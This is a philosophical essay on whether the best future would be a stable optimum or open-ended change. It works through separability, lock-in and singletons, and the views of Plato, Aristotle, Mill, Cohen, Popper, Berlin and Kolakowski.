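# Static perfection or open-ended change: which makes a future good?

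## What the question is and the terms it needs

Accounts of the best possible future differ on whether it would keep changing. Some describe a stable optimum, the best attainable state of the world, which people reach and then keep. The most familiar version is the static utopia, an imagined perfect society in which nothing important changes because nobody could improve it. On other accounts, a good future needs open-ended change, which keeps producing new kinds of things and has no final state as its goal. Political philosophers have debated the question in writing about utopias, moral philosophers in writing about boredom and purpose, and theologians in writing about heaven.

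Two imagined worlds illustrate the disagreement. Both last ten centuries and have the same number of people, with equally long lives. World S (for static) has 100 units of welfare every century, and its arts, knowledge and ways of living never change. World O (for open-ended) averages 90 units a century and never exceeds 100, but its people keep producing new arts, knowledge and ways of living. In total, World S has 1,000 units and World O has 900. The question is what, if anything, could make up for the 100 units that World O lacks.

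The shortfall equals a whole century of life in World S, which is a lot to give up, though it looks smaller as a share of the total. *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays by the philosopher William MacAskill, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse, defines a "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. It defines a "eutopia" as a future with at least 90 per cent of that value. If World S is a best feasible future and welfare is all that counts, World O just qualifies as a eutopia.

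The figures are complete, so World O's 90 already includes the delight people take in a new kind of music and the harm from their failed experiments. The fun of discovery and the lives saved by new medicines are therefore not extra reasons to prefer World O. Nor can change be defended as a way to find something better than World S, because the ceiling of 100 means that people in World O never do. Real planners can't be sure that change won't lead to something better. MacAskill argues that people today should act as if they had almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like, and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a state from which a society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. His argument supports keeping the future open while people are still working towards such an outcome, but it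 doesn't settle whether they should stop changing once they reach it.

### Welfare and final value

Welfare is how well a life or an experience goes for the one who has it. A toothache lowers it and an evening with friends usually raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the standard philosophical sense as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, and describes three kinds of theory. Hedonist theories count pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theories count getting what one wants, and objective list theories count certain goods whether or not a person enjoys or wants them. If a theorist puts discovery on the objective list, World O's welfare score already includes its discoveries and is still 100 points lower than the other world's.

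A bus ticket has instrumental value because it gets its holder to a friend's house. The friend's company has non-instrumental, or final, value if it is worth having for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference by asking repeatedly why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the questions have to end with the answer that something "just is" good.

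One of the main disputes about World O is whether novelty is good in itself. The philosopher William Frankena included "adventure and novelty" in his long list of intrinsic goods. He also included "peace, security", so a defender of World S could also cite the list. Such a list doesn't show how much of one good would make up for the loss of another, which we need to know to choose between the two worlds.

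Many philosophers use "intrinsic" and "final" value interchangeably. The difference matters for novelty, because a thing is new only in relation to what came before it. If someone writes a song today that is the first of its kind, and another composer independently writes the same notes a century later, the two songs have the same internal features but only the first is novel. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties and "final" for value that it has for its own sake, and they argue that some final values are not intrinsic. Their examples include an original painting, which people may value for its own sake because it is the original, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic can reply that the dress is only a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen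 answer that a wish for connection may explain how people came to value the dress without making it merely a means.

Their argument allows that novelty could be a final value but does not establish that it is one, and on the related case of rarity they expressly leave the substantive question open. But the argument does block a quick dismissal of novelty. G. E. Moore proposed testing for intrinsic value by imagining a thing in "absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would still be good. A thing that exists entirely alone has no predecessors to differ from, so the test would rule out novelty before anyone had argued about its value.

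### Adding up the centuries

The comparison of 1,000 with 900 also relies on separability, the assumption that what one moment or life adds to the total does not depend on which others exist. A till receipt normally works this way, since bread costs the same whatever else is in the basket. A two-for-one offer is an exception, because the price of the second loaf depends on buying the first.

The philosopher John Broome, in *The value of living longer*, states the assumption for times as a double condition. It must be possible to value what happens at each time independently of what happens at other times, and those separate values must together settle the value of the whole. For the two worlds this means that

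V = F(v₁, v₂, …, v₁₀),

where V is the value of the whole history, each v is the value of one century taken alone, and F is some rule for combining them. Plain addition is the simplest rule. Economists often use another, which gives less weight to later times.

World O never scores above 100 and scores below it in some centuries, so World S has at least as much welfare in every century and more in some. If each century's value is just its welfare, World S is better under any rule on which a better century makes for a better history. Someone who prefers World O must therefore say either that a century can contain something valuable besides welfare, or that the value of a history depends on how its centuries relate to one another.

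One of Broome's cases supports the second answer, though it concerns length of life, not novelty. Two countries each have exactly two people alive at every moment, and everyone who ever lives in either country has the same constant level of wellbeing. The only difference is that people in the first country live twice as long. At any single moment the countries are equally good, so if times were separable, their histories would be equally good too. Yet most people think the longer lives are better. Broome's *Population, separability, and discounting* adds a case about equality. In one population, some people spend their whole lives at level 1 and others at level 2. In a second population, everybody starts at level 1 and rises to level 2. At every moment each population has one person at each level, so comparing them moment by moment misses that only the second treats people's whole lives equally.

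A defender of separability can accept the odd result and deny that it matters how wellbeing is divided into lives. Broome calls this view "separatism", grants that it might have a philosophical defence, and rejects it as implausible. So his case is as strong as the intuition about longer lives, which is fairly strong. It gives someone who favours World O a precedent for a value that no single moment contains. Novelty would be another such value, since nobody can tell whether a century's music is new by looking at that century alone.

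Separability cannot be restored simply by crediting each century of World O with ten extra points for its newness, even though this would bring the two worlds level at 1,000. Broome calls this kind of move "dispersion", which means taking a value that seems to belong to the whole and dividing it among the parts. He objects that an arbitrary division is pointless, because one must already know the value of the whole to decide how much to give each part. Ten points a century is an arbitrary division of this kind, since the figure is chosen to produce the desired total.

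Separability can also fail between lives. *The Saturation View*, a draft on population ethics from the research organisation Forethought, holds that variety is valuable for its own sake and accepts some violation of separability as a result.

### Novelty, variety and improvement

People who praise a changing world often conflate variety, novelty and improvement, which can occur separately. A museum has variety because it holds many different kinds of things. If its curators never buy, sell or move anything, it stays just as varied but contains nothing new. A machine that prints random numbers has novelty, since it keeps producing strings of digits nobody has seen before, but the thousandth page is no better than the first. A patient's recovery from pneumonia is an improvement, meaning a change from a worse state to a better one, but it is not novel, because millions of people have made the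 same recovery.

Novelty also depends on whether something is new to a person or new to history. A three-hundred-year-old folk song is new to a child hearing it for the first time. World S can supply any amount of novelty to individual people, as long as new people keep arriving to learn what their grandparents knew, but it cannot supply anything new to history after its first century.

World O has novelty by definition, but it may or may not improve. Its scores might climb by two points a century, from 81 to 99, or they might swing between 80 and 100, with new arts and customs in every century but no lasting gain. Both sequences average 90 and add up to 900. Someone who cares about improvement will prefer the climb, while someone who cares only about novelty has no reason so far to choose between them. Neither sequence shows how varied World O is at any one time. Its people might all take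 up each new way of living together and drop the old one, in which case the world would keep changing while everyone in it lived the same way.

### What may stand still

"Never changes" is just as vague, because it could apply to at least four things: a person's experiences, a culture, a society's institutions, and the values that govern that society. Any of these can stay fixed while others change.

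A village whose songs, crafts and festivals have stayed the same for three hundred years has a static culture, but a girl growing up there still has new experiences, such as her first harvest, her first quarrel and the death of a grandparent. Conversely, a man who listens to the same ten records every night repeats his experiences, even if the culture around him keeps changing as his city's many musicians invent new styles.

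Institutions and values can also change independently of each other. A country can keep its parliament, courts and electoral law for a century while its science and dress change greatly. The British Parliament was much the same institution when it supported the slave trade by statute as when it outlawed the trade in 1807, but the moral outlook of its members and of those who petitioned them had changed. A society may also keep one value, such as care for the sick, while replacing the institutions that serve it several times, from charity hospitals to public insurance.

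In World S, as described, culture, institutions and values stay the same. Whether its people keep having new experiences depends on how long they live. Someone who lives for eighty years still hears each old song for the first time, but someone who lives through all ten centuries has the same experiences again and again. Boredom is therefore a much stronger objection to World S if its people live very long lives.

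### Who governs, and what becomes permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A national government is similar on a small scale, because towns, firms and families within its borders make their own choices but cannot overrule it. A multipolar world, like the present world of sovereign states, has several independent powers and none above them. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

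Whether a world is a singleton or multipolar does not determine whether it is World S or World O. Bostrom's examples of singletons range from a world dictatorship to a democratic world republic, and they include a single moral code that enough people follow and enforce. He writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic"; it could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, and it might deliberately increase the diversity inside it. A multipolar world could also be static, since rival powers could settle into a balance that none of them can upset, and each could keep its own society fixed within its borders.

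Lock-in is a state of affairs in which some feature of the world, such as its values or rulers, has become practically permanent. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. Engineers could have chosen many gauges for the first lines, but once thousands of miles of track were down, changing the gauge became so expensive that most countries kept what they had. Trains still went from steam to diesel to electric power, which shows that locking in one feature need not lock in the rest.

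Lock-in is hard to define precisely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) considers defining it as a state that a society cannot leave, but objects that this omits cases where rulers could change course but never will. Defining it as a state that persists leaves unclear what counts as persisting, since a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust keeps changing, but only within a narrow range. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, on which a feature is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before that time about how it would turn out in the long run, and significantly less afterwards. Forethought concedes that "notable" and "significantly" do not set a precise threshold.

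Single rule and permanence are separate conditions. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel combines them in a definition under which the values of a singleton run by artificial general intelligence are locked in if they are stable. Without stable values, a singleton might change its aims every generation. Stable values might also favour change, since the permanent rule could protect experiment or set a procedure by which people revise their other values. World O could then keep producing new ways of living under a law that nobody could repeal.

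## Why a perfect state might lose nothing by staying the same

One of the oldest reasons for keeping World S unchanged is that a change can only worsen something that is already as good as it can be. The Greek philosopher Plato gives this argument in Book 2 of the *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), in a discussion of which stories children should hear. Homer and other poets told of gods who visited cities disguised as strangers. Socrates, the dialogue's main speaker, wants to ban such stories because a god would never change his shape.

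Socrates considers whether something else could change a god, or whether a god could change himself. Outside influences have the least effect on things in good condition. Food, drink and hard work alter a healthy body less than a sickly one, and time alters a well-made house less than a poorly made one. Since a god is in the best possible condition, he is the least likely to be changed in this way. If he changed himself, he would become better or worse. He couldn't become better, because he lacks no beauty or excellence, and nobody willingly makes himself worse. Socrates concludes that a god stays as he is for ever.

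The point about outside influences is weak because durability is not the same as quality. A concrete bunker resists the weather better than an orchard does. The point about self-alteration is stronger, but it leaves out changes that make a thing neither better nor worse. A pianist who flawlessly plays one sonata tonight and a different one tomorrow has changed what she plays, but not how well. Plato's argument therefore shows that a perfect being has nothing to gain from changing, but not that it must lose something.

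The argument also offers little guidance for an imperfect society. The philosopher Karl Popper thought Plato treated nearly all change in the visible world as decay, but *Popper Chapter 4*, a set of university course notes, objects that a further change might restore something that has fallen short of perfection. Plato's reasoning applies to World S only if World S is perfect.

### Activities that are complete at every moment

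Aristotle's distinction between movements and complete activities suggests that people could still be active in a world that never changes. A movement, in his sense, aims at a result that it has not yet reached. Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* uses the example of building a temple. Fitting the stones together and fluting the columns are each only part of the work, which is complete only when the temple stands. Seeing, by contrast, is complete at any moment, because it lacks nothing that has to come later. Someone who looks at a mountain for a minute has not left part of the seeing unfinished. Aristotle says the same of pleasure, which is whole at any moment and does not become more complete by lasting longer.

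In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses verbs to distinguish activities that are complete at every moment from those that are complete only when they reach their end. A person who is seeing something has already seen it, and a person who is thinking has already thought. But a person who is learning something has not yet learnt it, and a patient who is being cured is not yet cured. Aristotle groups living well and being happy with seeing. He argues that if living well were like losing weight, which stops when a person is thin enough, it too would have to stop at some point.

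Scholars disagree about how closely to connect these two texts. Burnyeat (2022) argues in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* that Aristotle probably wrote the *Metaphysics* passage, but not for the book in which it now appears, and that readers should not import its distinction into the *Ethics*. *Being as Activity* replies to Burnyeat and defends the passage's place in the *Metaphysics*. The *Ethics* also treats seeing and pleasure as complete activities, so that part of the case for stasis doesn't depend on the dispute, but the claim that living well passes the verb test does rely on the *Metaphysics* passage.

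If Aristotle is right, the people of World S can be fully active. They can look at paintings, think about proofs they already know and enjoy one another's company, and none of these activities has to lead to anything new. They will have more trouble with projects that do. A woman who loves building temples needs temples left to build, and in a world that never changes she can keep working only if old temples fall down and she rebuilds them as they were.

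People do like change, but Aristotle attributes this to a defect in us. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he quotes a poet's line that "change in all things is sweet" and explains that we are perishable and made of more than one element. What suits one element is unnatural to another, so nothing pleases us all the time. A god, he says, has a simple nature and always enjoys one simple pleasure. Aristotle also observes that some pleasures attract people because they drive out pain, and that some people make themselves thirsty on purpose to enjoy drinking. A defender of World S could likewise say that novelty relieves our restlessness, and that a being without restlessness would have no use for it.

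Book 10 also offers an explanation of why new things delight us only for a while. The mind is intensely active at first, as when someone looks hard at an object, but later its activity slackens and the pleasure fades with it. On this account, a song stops thrilling a listener because she is tired, not because the song has become worse, and a new song helps by waking up her attention.

This explanation of why people enjoy novelty doesn't assume that novelty has final value, but it doesn't prove that it has none. People might enjoy new things because their attention tires easily and also be right that discovery is good in itself. It also doesn't follow that humans should live like Aristotle's god. If our nature is compound, the best life for us may well alternate between work and rest, or company and solitude. A society could provide that alternation without changing as a whole, by repeating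 the same good year, with its seasons and festivals, forever.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a stable optimum can do without gods and without Aristotle's theory of pleasure. In its modern form it needs only four premises:

1. A best state exists. Among the states of the world that people could bring about, there is at least one that no other state beats.
2. The value of a history is the sum of the values of its moments, and each moment's value depends on that moment alone.
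3. The state that people have reached is the best one.
4. They can keep it.

From these premises it follows that no future is better than the one in which people keep the state they have. Let M be the value of the best state, and let v₁, v₂, …, vₙ be the values of the n moments in any other future of the same length. No moment can be worth more than M, so

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≤ nM,

and nM is the value of the constant future. If the future never ends, the sums may be infinite, but the constant future is still at least as good as its rival at every moment.

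The sign in the middle is "less than or equal to", which allows a tie. World O falls behind World S because it averages 90 units a century, not because it changes. A third world that moved through ten very different cultures, each worth 100 units, would total 1,000 and tie with World S. The four premises support the claim that people lose nothing by staying in a perfect state, but they give no reason to forbid a change to another state that is just as good.

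Premise 2 combines separability with simple addition, so it excludes any value that belongs to a history as a whole. Later sections examine possible values of that kind, including novelty and improvement. The other premises concern what is possible and what people have achieved. MacAskill's doubts about what the best futures look like are a reason not to act on premise 3 yet.

Premise 4 is also less simple than it looks, because keeping one thing constant often means changing another. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so a society that stopped developing new drugs would not keep its level of welfare. The proof also compares only futures that last equally long. If World S lasted ten centuries and a changing world, thanks to its inventions, survived for eleven at an average of 95 units per century, the changing world would total 1,045 units and World S 1,000. A defender of stasis therefore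 has to show that people could keep the best state for at least as long as any rival future could last.

### When no state is best

Premise 1 is true if people can bring about only a finite number of states and each state has a numerical value, because a finite list of numbers always contains a largest one. But if infinitely many states are attainable, there may be no best state.

Suppose the attainable levels of value are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, given by 1 − 1/n for each positive whole number n. They get as close to 1 as anyone likes, but none reaches it. For every level there is a better one, so there is no best state for people to keep.

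A society that climbs the list one step per period, with 0 in the first, 1/2 in the second and 2/3 in the third, eventually overtakes one that stays at 0.9 for ever. It reaches 0.9 in the tenth period and does better than the constant society in every period after that. By the 44th period it has made up its early losses, with a running total of about 39.63 against 39.60, and its lead then grows without limit. The same thing happens, though later, if the constant society stays at any higher level below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999.

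This result doesn't assume that rising is good in itself. Both societies' totals are plain sums, as premise 2 requires, and the climbing society ranks higher only because it spends endless time at higher levels. If both societies ended after 40 periods, the one at 0.9 would have the larger total. If people could choose any level at the outset, they could always improve on one constant history by choosing another at a higher level, so the lack of a maximum level does not by itself favour change over stasis.

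A defender of stasis can also claim only that a state is nearly best, rather than best. A society at 0.99 would gain less than 0.01 in any period by moving, since every attainable level is below 1. It may reasonably decide that such small gains aren't worth the effort or the risk of a serious mistake, although over an endless future they would add up to more than any fixed loss. This reply works only if the levels approach an upper limit. If they ran 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, no state would be nearly best, and a society that stopped at any level would give up arbitrarily large gains.

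### Keeping what already exists

People may also have reason to keep a good state that is not the best one. G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a collection of Cohen's writings, the essay began as a response to a proposal that Cohen's Oxford college, All Souls, accept outside funding. Cohen's conservatism is about keeping valuable things, and he did not support the Conservative Party.

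Suppose a town could demolish an old library worth 100 units of value and build one worth 105. Someone who cares only about total value would build the new one. Cohen gives three reasons to hesitate. People can value the old library as the particular thing it is, not just for the amount of value in it. They can also value it for its special relation to them, perhaps because they learnt to read there. And they should accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material to improve. This bias toward keeping what exists has limits, according to a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that contains Cohen's essay, so a sufficiently better library could still justify demolition.

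The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects that valuing particular things doesn't commit anyone to favouring those that already exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, discusses his example of a painter named Jill. She wants to paint new pictures. She isn't trying to maximise the amount of art in the world, and she doesn't much care about preserving it. She might even destroy one of her own paintings to make another that she knows will be less good. Jill cares about particular works, as Cohen recommends, without being a conservative.

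Quigley accepts the objection and bases the case on attachment instead. People become attached to things that form part of their lives, and breaking that attachment hurts. Nobody is attached to a library that doesn't exist, so people have a reason to favour the old one. One might answer that people should try to get over such feelings. Quigley replies that a person who is always looking for improvements may have a less happy life than one who is content, even if most of the improvements succeed. His example is a marriage in which one partner is always ready to leave for somebody slightly better.

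That seems a good defence of some conservatism in human lives, but it adds less to the case for World S than it might appear to. If we should keep old things because losing them hurts and contentment makes people happier, the two worlds' welfare scores already include those effects. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, describes how someone who wants to maximise value can similarly explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. The old library would then be worth more than 100.

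A conservative who wants an independent reason for stasis has to hold that destroying a valuable thing is bad beyond any loss in total value. In a case that Quigley also discusses, the philosopher O'Brien isolates this idea by comparing two histories. In the first, a valuable object has always existed until a certain moment, then disappears forever. In the second, the object first appears at that moment and then lasts forever. It exists for equally long in both, but it is destroyed only in the first. Quigley grants that someone might prefer the second history, but doubts that such an abstract preference explains why people feel so strongly about keeping things. Anyone who does think the second history is better has also given up premise 2, because the order of events makes it better, not the value of any single moment.

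Even if Cohen is right, his bias is a reason against replacing things, not against adding new ones. A town that builds a second library next to its old one destroys nothing. World S adds no new arts or ways of living, so defending it takes more than a reason to protect the old ones.

### Mill's stationary state

John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), defended a society that stands still in some respects so that it can improve in others. His chapter on the stationary state describes an economy in which wealth and population have stopped growing. Earlier economists had mostly dreaded this, but Mill thought it would on the whole be a considerable improvement on the England of his day, where people spent their lives pushing past one another to get richer. He argued that the most advanced countries needed a fairer distribution of wealth and a limit on population more than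 greater production. He also disliked the thought of a world so full that farmers had ploughed up every wild place and nobody could be alone.

Mill thought a culture could keep improving in a stationary economy. He expected as much room as ever for moral and social progress and for improving what he called "the Art of Living", and he thought that art more likely to improve once people were no longer preoccupied with "the art of getting on". Inventors would also keep inventing, but their machines would shorten the working day instead of only adding to wealth.

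World O would be stationary in Mill's sense if its wealth and population stayed level while its arts and customs changed. The four-premise argument goes much further than Mill did, because it applies to everything that affects the value of a moment, including the art of living. Mill could agree that a society can reach a point where it has enough people and goods, but still deny that anyone had yet found the best way to live.

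## Popper, Berlin and Kolakowski against unchanging utopias

Mill wanted wealth and population to stand still so that the art of living could keep improving. Half a century later, the novelist H. G. Wells (1905) wanted nearly everything to keep changing. In *A Modern Utopia*, he complained that earlier authors, writing before Darwin, had imagined "perfect and static States" in which each contented generation followed another exactly like it. He thought a modern utopia had to be "not static but kinetic", a stage on a long climb.

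Wells also complained that the people in most utopias are healthy, handsome and well dressed but have no personalities. They reminded him of the printed key to a large group portrait, where each figure has a numbered oval for a face. He doubted anyone could stand a month of the very public virtue that Thomas More planned for his *Utopia*. Wells thought people want to live in a community for the sake of the individuals they will meet there, and need a society that improves those meetings and clashes. He refused to give his utopians a perfectly logical scientific language, because it would suit only a species that had finished working out how to think. Instead, they would speak a blend of many languages that every speaker would alter a little.

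Wells also made his utopia a single World State, because epidemics and flying machines would soon cross the borders of anything smaller. He wanted both continual change and one world government, a combination that Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows.

Wells enjoyed utopias, so this was a large concession, but he hardly argued for it. Darwin's theory explains how species change but doesn't show that change is good, since parasites evolve too. Wells also called his stages an "ascent", which suggests that each is better than the last. If so, he was denying premise 3 of the case for a stable optimum, that people have already reached the best state. He gave no reason for people to keep changing if they did reach it. Karl Popper, Isaiah Berlin and Leszek Kolakowski, who all wrote with twentieth-century totalitarian states in mind, offered fuller arguments against different premises.

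### Designing a whole society

Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, distinguished two ways of reforming a society. Utopian engineers first decide what the ideal society is, then rebuild the existing one to match. Piecemeal engineers look for the worst evils and change one institution at a time. They might introduce unemployment insurance, set up a court of arbitration or reform the schools, and if a reform goes wrong, they can adjust it without much damage.

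Popper argues against the utopian method, although it sounds more rational to know where one is going before setting out. His argument begins with how people learn. We find out how institutions work by trial and error, and nobody has enough experience of rebuilding a whole society to predict the results. Mechanical engineers can design an entire factory on paper only because they and others have already made many mistakes with smaller machines. Social planners have no comparable experience, so their blueprint is bound to contain serious errors.

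The planners could correct their errors if they heard about them. But rebuilding a whole society at once requires a few people to hold a great deal of power, and it makes life harder for many others over a long period. The planners will receive so many complaints that they have to ignore or suppress most of them, including some about real faults in the plan. Even a benevolent dictator would find it hard to learn whether his measures were helping anyone.

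The work would probably also outlast the people who began it. Their successors might have another ideal, and the sacrifices already made could then have led in the wrong direction. Popper thought the method could be rescued only by also assuming that reason can settle once and for all what the ideal is and can identify the best means of reaching it. He believed that even keen Platonists could only appeal to intuition about the ideal itself. Planners whose intuitions differ have no rational way to settle their disagreement, and the stronger side will use force.

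Soviet history fits much of this account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes how collectivising farming sharply cut output and caused some ten million deaths, partly through a famine the planners had not intended and partly through the killing of peasants who resisted. Popper used a milder Soviet example in 1945. After the first attempt to sweep away the old economy ended in breakdown, Lenin brought back money, markets and some private property, which Popper considered a kind of piecemeal engineering. These cases don't separate the effects of a bad blueprint from those of a brutal government, but Popper argued that such a blueprint tends to require something like a brutal government.

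He argues mainly against premise 3. If nobody can design the best society, people who have just built a society from a blueprint have little reason to believe it is the best. He also questions premise 4, that they can keep it, since a later generation may not share the founders' ideal.

Neither point implies that a perfect state would be bad if people reached it. Popper expressly did not object that ideals are unattainable, because people had once said the same about civil peace. He wrote that a piecemeal engineer may hope humanity will one day achieve an ideal state. Suppose the people of World S got there through three thousand years of small reforms, testing each one and listening to everyone who disliked it. Nobody imposed a blueprint on them, so Popper's case against utopian engineering doesn't apply.

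He could still ask how the people of World S know they have reached the best state. If we learn only by trial and error, a society that stops trying new things can't discover that it was wrong, or that a new disease or a change in the climate has made its old arrangements worse. That is a good reason to keep hearing complaints and permitting what Mill called experiments in living, but only an instrumental one. World S by stipulation has no better state to find, so searching would only let its people know that they could stop.

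Piecemeal reform might also stop without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose a town's shops close on Sundays because there are no buses, and the buses don't run because the shops are closed. Opening only the shops would fail, and so would running only the buses. Reformers who made one change at a time might leave the town as it was, even though everyone would be better off with both changes. Popper could allow them to try the two together for a month, but then his method needs a way to decide which changes to combine.

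Popper's moral theory gives a society even less reason to keep changing once its troubles are over. He held that public policy should aim mainly to relieve misery. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that a suffering person makes a moral claim on our help, while someone already doing well makes no similar claim to be made happier. On that view, people in a world without suffering would have little duty to reform it. They might still want new discoveries and freer discussion, both of which Popper prized, but they would need a different argument for them.

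### Whether Plato wanted to abolish change

Popper regarded Plato as the great example of a utopian engineer. He read Plato as teaching "that change is evil, and that rest is divine", and as basing his ideal city on the old aristocracies of Sparta and Crete because they seemed to have resisted change the longest. Plato thought revolutions begin when members of the ruling class quarrel, so he designed a ruling class that would never divide. To make a fresh start, the philosophers in the *Republic* send everyone over the age of ten out of the city and bring up the remaining children themselves. Plato compares them to painters cleaning a canvas. Popper objected that the painters, their plans and their standards of decency are all part of the picture they propose to wipe out.

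According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars of ancient philosophy accused Popper of ignoring Plato's historical setting, using slanted translations and missing the irony in the dialogues, and they exposed errors in his scholarship. Another reply is that the city of the *Republic* is not meant to eliminate change, and that Plato offers better tools for thinking about political change than Popper does. On this view, Popper also treats liberal democracy as the standard for deciding which political changes are rational. That would give history a proper destination, although he attacked other philosophers for believing that it had one.

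Some of Popper's own quotations support Plato's defenders. In the *Laws*, Plato calls change a grave danger to anything "except" an evil thing, so he evidently thought that a bad city could change for the better. He even imagined a lucky meeting between a young tyrant and a wise lawgiver that would turn the worst kind of government into a good one. Popper answered that such an improvement would be valuable only if people then tried to make it permanent, but he put that remark in brackets as his own inference. The quotations don't make clear how much change Plato would have allowed in a good city after its founding.

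Popper can be right about blueprints for society even if he is wrong about Plato. Planners who don't know how a society works are dangerous whether they want the finished society to stay the same or to keep changing. A government could impose permanent innovation, ignore all complaints about it and make the same mistakes.

### Goods that exclude one another

Popper doubted that anyone could identify the best society. The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin (1988), in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, doubted that there was one to identify. In this address, given in Turin and printed by The New York Review of Books, he recalled his discovery that most of the great Western thinkers he had read shared three propositions:

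- Every genuine question has one true answer, and all other answers are errors.
- There is a dependable way to find the true answers.
- The true answers are compatible with one another and form a single whole.

If these propositions hold for questions about how to live, it makes sense to speak of a perfect life and a perfect society, even if human beings are too weak or too ignorant to achieve them. Berlin had argued in an earlier essay, *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West* (1978), that utopias are static because their authors suppose that human nature is fixed and that all people have the same basic goals. When a society has met all those goals together, nobody in it has any reason to want something else.

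Thinkers who believed in historical change could make a similar assumption. As Berlin read them, Hegel and Marx gave up timeless truths and described history as a long series of conflicts in which people's outlook keeps changing. But they expected the conflicts to end in harmony, so their histories resemble World O until that point and World S after it.

Berlin came to reject the third proposition through reading Machiavelli, who wanted to revive something like the Roman Republic. Such a state needs proud, resourceful citizens who will fight for it. Christianity recommends humility, patience in suffering and hope for another world, and others will trample on people who live that way. Machiavelli preferred the Roman virtues without calling the Christian ones false, and he offered no higher standard by which to choose. Berlin found the same kind of conflict in ordinary life. One person thinks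 we should always tell the truth, while another thinks some truths are too painful to tell. A society may have to restrict some people's liberty in order to feed others. Berlin concluded that a perfect whole containing all good things is "conceptually incoherent", and that some choices involve a loss that nothing can make up for.

Conflict between goods does not by itself refute premise 1, that a best state exists. A pupil with ten free hours a week can't spend all ten on the violin and all ten with friends, but there might still be a best way to divide the time. The stable optimum is only the best *attainable* state, so its defenders can admit that it contains less of some goods than people would like.

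To threaten premise 1, Berlin also needs the claim that no common scale ranks the possible compromises. Suppose that people can choose among three societies, and that we can measure the liberty and equality in each per century:

| Society | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 9 | 3 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 |
| Equal | 3 | 9 |

If a unit of liberty counted for twice as much as a unit of equality, the free society would score 21 and each of the others 15, so the free society would be the best state despite the conflict. But if there is no correct rate of exchange between the two goods, none of these societies is better than another, because each has more of one good and less of the other. Berlin's account of the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico suggests that there is no such rate, since he describes the values of different civilisations as incommensurable, meaning that they have no common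 measure.

Without a common scale, the four-premise argument loses M, the value of the best state, on which its proof relied. Its defender can still claim that people in the mixed society would make no mistake by staying as they are, since nothing in the table beats it. But they would also make no mistake by becoming freer and less equal. The argument no longer proves that a constant future is at least as good as every other, though this gives a changing future no advantage.

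In some cases, a society could do better by alternating than by staying mixed. A century of the free society followed by a century of the equal one would contain 12 units of liberty and 12 of equality, while two centuries of the mixed society would contain only 10 of each. But the average person could get the same 12 and 12 without any change if half of the people lived permanently in a free country and the other half in an equal one. This would be variety without change, as in a static version of the coexisting communities in Robert Nozick's framework for utopia. Alternating also wouldn't be better in every respect than two centuries of the free society, which would contain 18 units of liberty and 6 of equality, because it would add equality only by reducing liberty.

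Berlin rejected the view that values are only tastes, which a defender of World S might use to argue that a society that suits its members' tastes has no reason to consider anyone else's. If one person prefers coffee and another prefers champagne, they have nothing to discuss, but a modern reader can understand what the ancient Greeks admired, see how a human being could live by it, and still condemn parts of it. Berlin called his view pluralism, to distinguish it from relativism. He also said that the ends people can intelligibly live for are many but "not infinitely many", so pluralism alone doesn't imply an endless supply of new ones.

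Berlin's history of culture also gives little support to the view that change is always a gain. Vico described the warriors of Homer's Greece as cruel and oppressive, but their society produced the *Iliad*, and no later society could produce another. When a people's way of seeing the world disappears, the kind of art that depended on it disappears too. Berlin did not see Racine as an advance on Sophocles. On this account, cultural history contains much more novelty than improvement, at least in the arts, and each new form of life may displace an old one that we had reason to keep.

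### Needs that keep growing

Even if a common scale existed and some state ranked highest on it, people might not stay content with it, because human needs expand. Kolakowski (1982) made this argument in *The Death of Utopia Reconsidered*. He was a Polish philosopher whom the communist government had expelled from his post at Warsaw University in 1968. He defined a utopia as a final condition that people can bring about by their own efforts and that leaves nothing to correct.

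Kolakowski suggested that wolves could conceivably live in universal brotherhood, because their needs are limited and could all be satisfied. Human beings are free and creative, so they keep acquiring new aims, and their needs can grow without limit. Such needs can't all be satisfied, and they bring people into conflict, since your new project may require the land or attention that I want for mine. A society could satisfy everyone completely only if its members had stopped forming new aims. Kolakowski also claimed that changes in technology, science, art and social institutions are all responses to dissatisfaction, suffering or some challenge. People with nothing to be dissatisfied about would make no such changes, so their society would stagnate.

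Kolakowski thought the most consistent utopian was Dom Deschamps, an eighteenth-century writer who imagined a society of people so alike that any of them could replace any other. Campanella and Marx promised both complete happiness and continued progress, which Kolakowski considered inconsistent. Charles Fourier noticed the problem and tried to plan a society in which people could compete and distinguish themselves without becoming enemies.

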